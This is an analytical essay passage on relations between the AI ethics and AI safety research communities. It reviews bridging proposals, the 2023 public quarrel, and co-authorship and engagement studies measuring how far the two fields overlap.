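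Its examples include language models that run fake online personas and machine learning in critical infrastructure, where an accident could kill many people. It does not propose that every group move to this middle ground. It also acknowledges the practical problem that existing methods for exploring the future favour either deep technical expertise or broad participation, and that none combines the two well.

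Prunkl and Whittlestone made a similar suggestion in 2020, with a window of 5 to 10 years. The break-in at Hugging Face falls within that window. A researcher who had taken their advice would have been studying the right years, but could easily have expected much weaker systems in 2026, because forecasts then tended to put very advanced AI decades away. Medium-term research still depends on forecasting the pace of progress, but over a shorter period, so mistakes come to light sooner.

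### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas explicitly took up the 2019 call to build a bridge. They doubted that the two sides would soon resolve their differences and asked what they could do in the meantime. They proposed an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a particular policy or action while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in constitutional law in the 1990s. Judges can agree on how to decide a case without sharing a general theory of justice. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit situations where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that depended on such an agreement.

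They also describe three earlier technologies to show why a united community has more influence:

- Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, above all in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. The debate fixed a caricature of the field, and researchers missed a chance to press together for responsible development.
- Biologists alarmed by recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards.
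- Technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept a high level of consensus on concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

Three chosen cases can't prove much, and Stix and Maas say only that fragmentation "may have contributed" to the bad outcome. The successes are also imperfect precedents. The scientists who opposed missile defence seem to have shared an understanding of nuclear deterrence as well as a goal, so their success is better evidence for unity than for agreement without common reasons. The Universal Declaration is a better example of that kind of agreement.

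Under the proposal, people concerned with present harms and people concerned with the distant future can support the same policy without either side having to convert the other. For example, both could support rules that restrict opaque systems for steering what people see and do, or that force their operators to be transparent. People concerned with present harms could support them because companies and officials already use such tools for surveillance and manipulation. Others might fear that a later government would use better tools to lock in its own values indefinitely. Stix and Maas see similar opportunities for agreement in military AI, disinformation and research with obvious potential for misuse.

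Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind has limits. It can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far it extends, and a change in the technology may suddenly expose the old dispute. It is a stopgap, and if the two sides settle on one policy early, they may stop discussing the issue before they find another that both would prefer. It can also become a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements tied to specific, actionable measures. They also acknowledge that their whole case assumes AI policy is urgent, which others might dispute.

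Specific measures also pose a difficulty, because people's reasons for a rule affect how they want to write it. Suppose both sides agree that developers should take more care before releasing models that criminals could misuse. A researcher who tests models for bias needs access to them and will want broad exceptions, while one who fears loss of control may want almost none, so they still have to discuss their reasons.

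### What the replies change

Prunkl and Whittlestone correct the vocabulary of the 2019 comment more than its thesis. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described how others divided the field, but they addressed their advice to "long-termists" and "short-termists" as if each group had one set of reasons. Advice to use long-range forecasts is much more likely to persuade someone who studies present harms out of concern for the worst off than someone who studies them because long-range forecasts seem worthless.

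The claim that near- and long-term issues are connected still holds, and the example of lasting inequality strengthens it. That example gives people who study present systems a reason to look decades ahead, even if they never expect superhuman AI. Stix and Maas add a practical method, which the comment's abstract lacks, but it applies only to policy.

How much of the divide to bridge is a separate question. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish between connecting problems, communities and worldviews, and doubt that connecting communities or worldviews is always feasible or desirable. An incompletely theorized agreement can connect problems without connecting worldviews.

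Such an agreement does not settle how to divide money between those problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone advise researchers to state openly whether they prioritize extreme risks, which would prevent some misunderstandings but would not settle the funding question either.

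## Has the divide narrowed or deepened since 2019?

The public argument between AI ethics and AI safety became much angrier in 2023. But the topics the two groups study have probably moved closer together since 2019, and the groups have sometimes had the same political opponents. It is harder to say whether they collaborate more, because the largest study of co-authorship between them did not compare years.

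### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 1,000 signatures from researchers and technology leaders, and the number later passed 30,000.

The letter calling for an AI pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models whose authors objected within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic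 Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, traces the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company heads' signatures made critics more suspicious. Sætra and Danaher quote the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected an attempt to slow or misdirect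 the EU's AI Act. The law professor Ryan Calo replied that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, corrupting information and using up natural resources.

Sætra and Danaher proposed separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. How likely AI is to cause extinction is a different question from who gains from talking about it. Bryson's complaint was about who gains, so a better estimate of the risk would not answer it. Someone can consistently believe both that AI might kill everyone and that OpenAI's chief executive has commercial reasons for saying so.

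The two questions are harder to separate in practice. Outsiders can't check a forecast of extinction themselves, so they have to judge the forecasters, and they can reasonably ask what those forecasters stand to gain. Sætra and Danaher expected some critics to reject their risk grid, including Gebru and Torres, who link concern about extinction to eugenics.

In a July 2023 post, the opening of which OODA Loop republished, Bender called it ahistorical to describe the quarrel as a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. A schism implies that the two groups were once united, and the history mostly supports Bender's objection. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-century problems of control theory and, more recently, to the rationalist and effective altruist movements.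 Many members of the two groups had never had much to do with each other.

That essay, published in December 2023, argues that the two camps are largely stereotypes. It identifies one main difference between them, how likely they think uncontrollable AI is, and attributes many of their other disputes to it, including those over urgency, funding and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. On other questions, people's views don't divide neatly by camp. Someone can doubt that current AI is a great leap forward and still worry about extinction, or think the danger is real and still believe that companies profit from talking about it.

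Some people from the safety side also caused friction by going to ethics conferences and asking researchers directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such questions may be ordinary among safety researchers, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated.

The 2023 essay says that the press and social media exaggerated the conflict, but its notes suggest that people felt strongly about it. The authors withheld several references because of "the sensitivity of the topic" and did not name the people they thanked for comments on drafts. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas later published a version at a leading AI ethics conference. It refers to tensions between "two overlapping communities", whereas the essay had described a "nascent, identity-based conflict between two groups".

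### Who writes with whom

Nobody had measured the separation between the communities when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described it. Roytburg and Miller measured it for twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They used keyword lists and then a language model to narrow 102,329 papers to 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They called a paper pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

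Their main result is a co-authorship homophily of 83.1%, meaning about five in six co-author links were between researchers in the same group. Homophily would be about 50% if the two groups were equal in size and their members ignored the divide when choosing co-authors, so researchers strongly prefer to work with their own side.

But Roytburg and Miller describe these as links between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Their network contains 4,564 authors with at least two papers each, and 51% of them were mixed, meaning their work touched both subjects. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within the group. In a network with only two groups, those rates imply an overall figure of exactly 83.1%, so the calculation seems to have either left out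 the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Either way, the headline figure obscures how many authors worked on both subjects.

The 51% figure has its own weakness, because a single keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed. Someone who had written ten papers on hate speech and mentioned "red teaming" in one would qualify. The two keyword lists also overlap in meaning, with "AI transparency" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list. The true share of people who work on both sides is probably well below half.

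Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of researchers a chain of co-authors connects. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if they assigned the labels at random. The two groups are therefore farther apart than chance would make them, though the figures for pairs within each group complicate this:

| Share of pairs connected | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
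|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Within 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Within 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, ethics researchers were less likely to be connected to one another than to safety researchers. Some of the apparent gap between the fields is a difference in how closely researchers within each field are connected. At seven steps, cross-group pairs no longer showed a statistically significant difference from the average for within-group pairs.

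Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. The share was still 52.9% with randomly shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share fell to zero, but it also did so in both of their randomised comparisons.

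The biggest limitation for judging change since 2019 is that they combined all six years in one network. A homophily of 83% would be encouraging if it had fallen from 95% in 2020, but discouraging if it had risen from 70%. They also left out journals and preprints, where much safety research appears.

### How often papers discuss the other field

Researchers can engage with another field without writing papers with its members. In the October 2026 version of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. Language models scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, or how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, or how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. The scores sort the papers into four modes:

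- Disengagement means that a paper does not take up the other field's positions.
- Compartmentalized coexistence means that it acknowledges both sets of concerns but keeps them apart.
- Critical bridging means that it addresses the disagreements and looks for work the fields can share.
- Radical confrontation means that it mainly tries to discredit the other side.

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. The other 163 were divided as follows:

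| Mode | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Among papers that engaged with the other field, more than a third from AI ethics were confrontational, compared with about one in fifteen from AI safety. This doesn't show that ethics researchers are more hostile in general, because the study leaves out forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers do much of their arguing. AI ethics researchers have also complained that AI safety gets more of the money and attention, which gives them more reason to criticize it in print.

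The 95.4% is easy to misread because the scoring instructions were much broader than the definition of disengagement. In the March 2026 version, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions between the fields. But they told the language models to give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field as a field, even if it works on that field's topics. An ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback, a method central to AI safety, would get that score unless it also discussed what safety researchers think.

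Most of these papers are probably silent because they have no reason to mention the other side, not because they refuse to engage with it. Someone who proposes a better fairness measure for credit scoring, for example, may have nothing against AI safety. Specialists rarely discuss the priorities of a neighbouring specialism, so identifying refusal would require knowing how often they do so elsewhere, such as how often computer vision papers take up the views of roboticists. Even among the disengaged papers, ethics papers drew 17% of their risk and mitigation categories from the safety side's list, and safety papers drew 28% of theirs from the ethics list.

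A human check of the scoring on 272 papers found agreement of 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is good enough to show that papers engaging with the other field are rare, but the sizes of the small groups are less certain. If the models had missed engagement in one of every hundred papers they scored as disengaged, the correction would add 34 engaged papers, more than the whole confrontational group.

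The 163 papers are also milder than the exchanges of 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had language models record the position each paper took on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions recorded, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with qualifications, and 1.4% contested it. Nobody independently checked this part of the coding, but the errors would have to be very large for open opposition to be common in these papers.

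### Are the topics growing more alike?

The March version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study reported that the two literatures were becoming more similar, with safety papers moving towards the typical ethics paper. They used a program to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists from the two fields year by year. They warned that AI writing tools might explain part of the recent rise in similarity by making scientific prose more uniform.

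The October version still includes the finding, with the same warning, but moves it from the main results to a supplement, where they describe figures of this kind as too high-level for detailed analysis. Language models are another possible explanation. Both fields turned to them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and papers about the same systems will share vocabulary whether or not their authors read each other.

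More detailed comparisons do show common ground. AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often for different purposes. Ethics researchers ask, for example, whether a person refused a loan can understand the explanation and act on it. Safety researchers are more likely to look inside the model and trace how it reached its answer.

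Doubt about what tests of AI systems can prove was the most common theme in the 163 papers that engage with the other field, appearing in about three-quarters of those from each side. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might only detect whether the sentence contains a negation. These are the same kind of mistake, so a shared standard for what counts as evidence would be useful to both fields.

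Concerns seem to spread between the fields more easily than methods. Papers that engaged with the other field were more likely than disengaged papers to discuss discrimination as a risk (42–50%, depending on the mode of engagement, against 35%), but less likely to work on fairness techniques (18–25% against 30%). These differences were not significant after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh corrected for the number of comparisons, so the pattern is only suggestive.

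### Institutions and alliances

Some institutions now try to bring the two groups together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as an existing effort to build bridges. Roytburg and Miller, who praise the association and addressed their study to it, report that its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a joint programme of the two Cambridge institutes where he and Cave worked in 2019. He also co-wrote *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) with Kasirzadeh, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others. It argues that making each AI system safe does not guarantee a good outcome when many of them interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh connect this with a concern from AI ethics that systems built from the same components may all fail in the same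 way. Cave co-wrote a 2025 review of why responsible AI is hard to put into practice, a subject closer to AI ethics. Between them, the two men have continued to work on what their 2019 paper called near- and long-term concerns.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 brought together people who had been on opposite sides in 2023. Its authors include Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, and Deborah Raji, whom Sætra and Danaher list among the critics of that year's warnings. Roytburg and Miller say the report largely neglects bias and fairness, but that is too harsh, because the report covers bias in the same chapter as loss of control.

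In a September 2025 AlgorithmWatch paper, Loi and colleagues criticize longtermism harshly but share some ground with it in substance. They are open to borrowing forecasting methods, provided that quantification doesn't obscure rights and justice. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had listed forecasting among the things short-termists could gain from the other side. Loi and colleagues also describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave a society unable to coordinate against existential threats, which is close to Kasirzadeh's account of small harms accumulating into a catastrophe.

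In American politics, the two groups are still rivals. Gage's *The AI Factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide with figures up to September 2026, describes the ethics and safety camps as competing for "regulatory oxygen". They also mean different things by "safety", which is about extinction for the safety camp and about bias and discrimination for the ethics camp.

The guide also identifies a newer faction, the "AI populists", whose main concern is who holds power. They see surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as serious problems and as a way to organise people against concentrated wealth. Baum had hoped that present harms would lead people to care about future generations, but the populists use the same harms to recruit for a different cause. They don't fit into either of the two camps.

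The clearest case of shared interests is preserving states' ability to regulate AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Gage describes opponents ranging from Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left to Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon on the right, and more than 290 state lawmakers had already opposed overriding state laws. These were politicians, not researchers, but both camps had something to lose because a freeze could have blocked state rules on biased hiring software as well as rules for the most powerful models.

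The alliance against a moratorium on state AI laws resembles the easiest form of the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, because its members don't have to agree on what a law should say. Opponents of federal limits on state laws have also had to keep fighting. In December 2025, an executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
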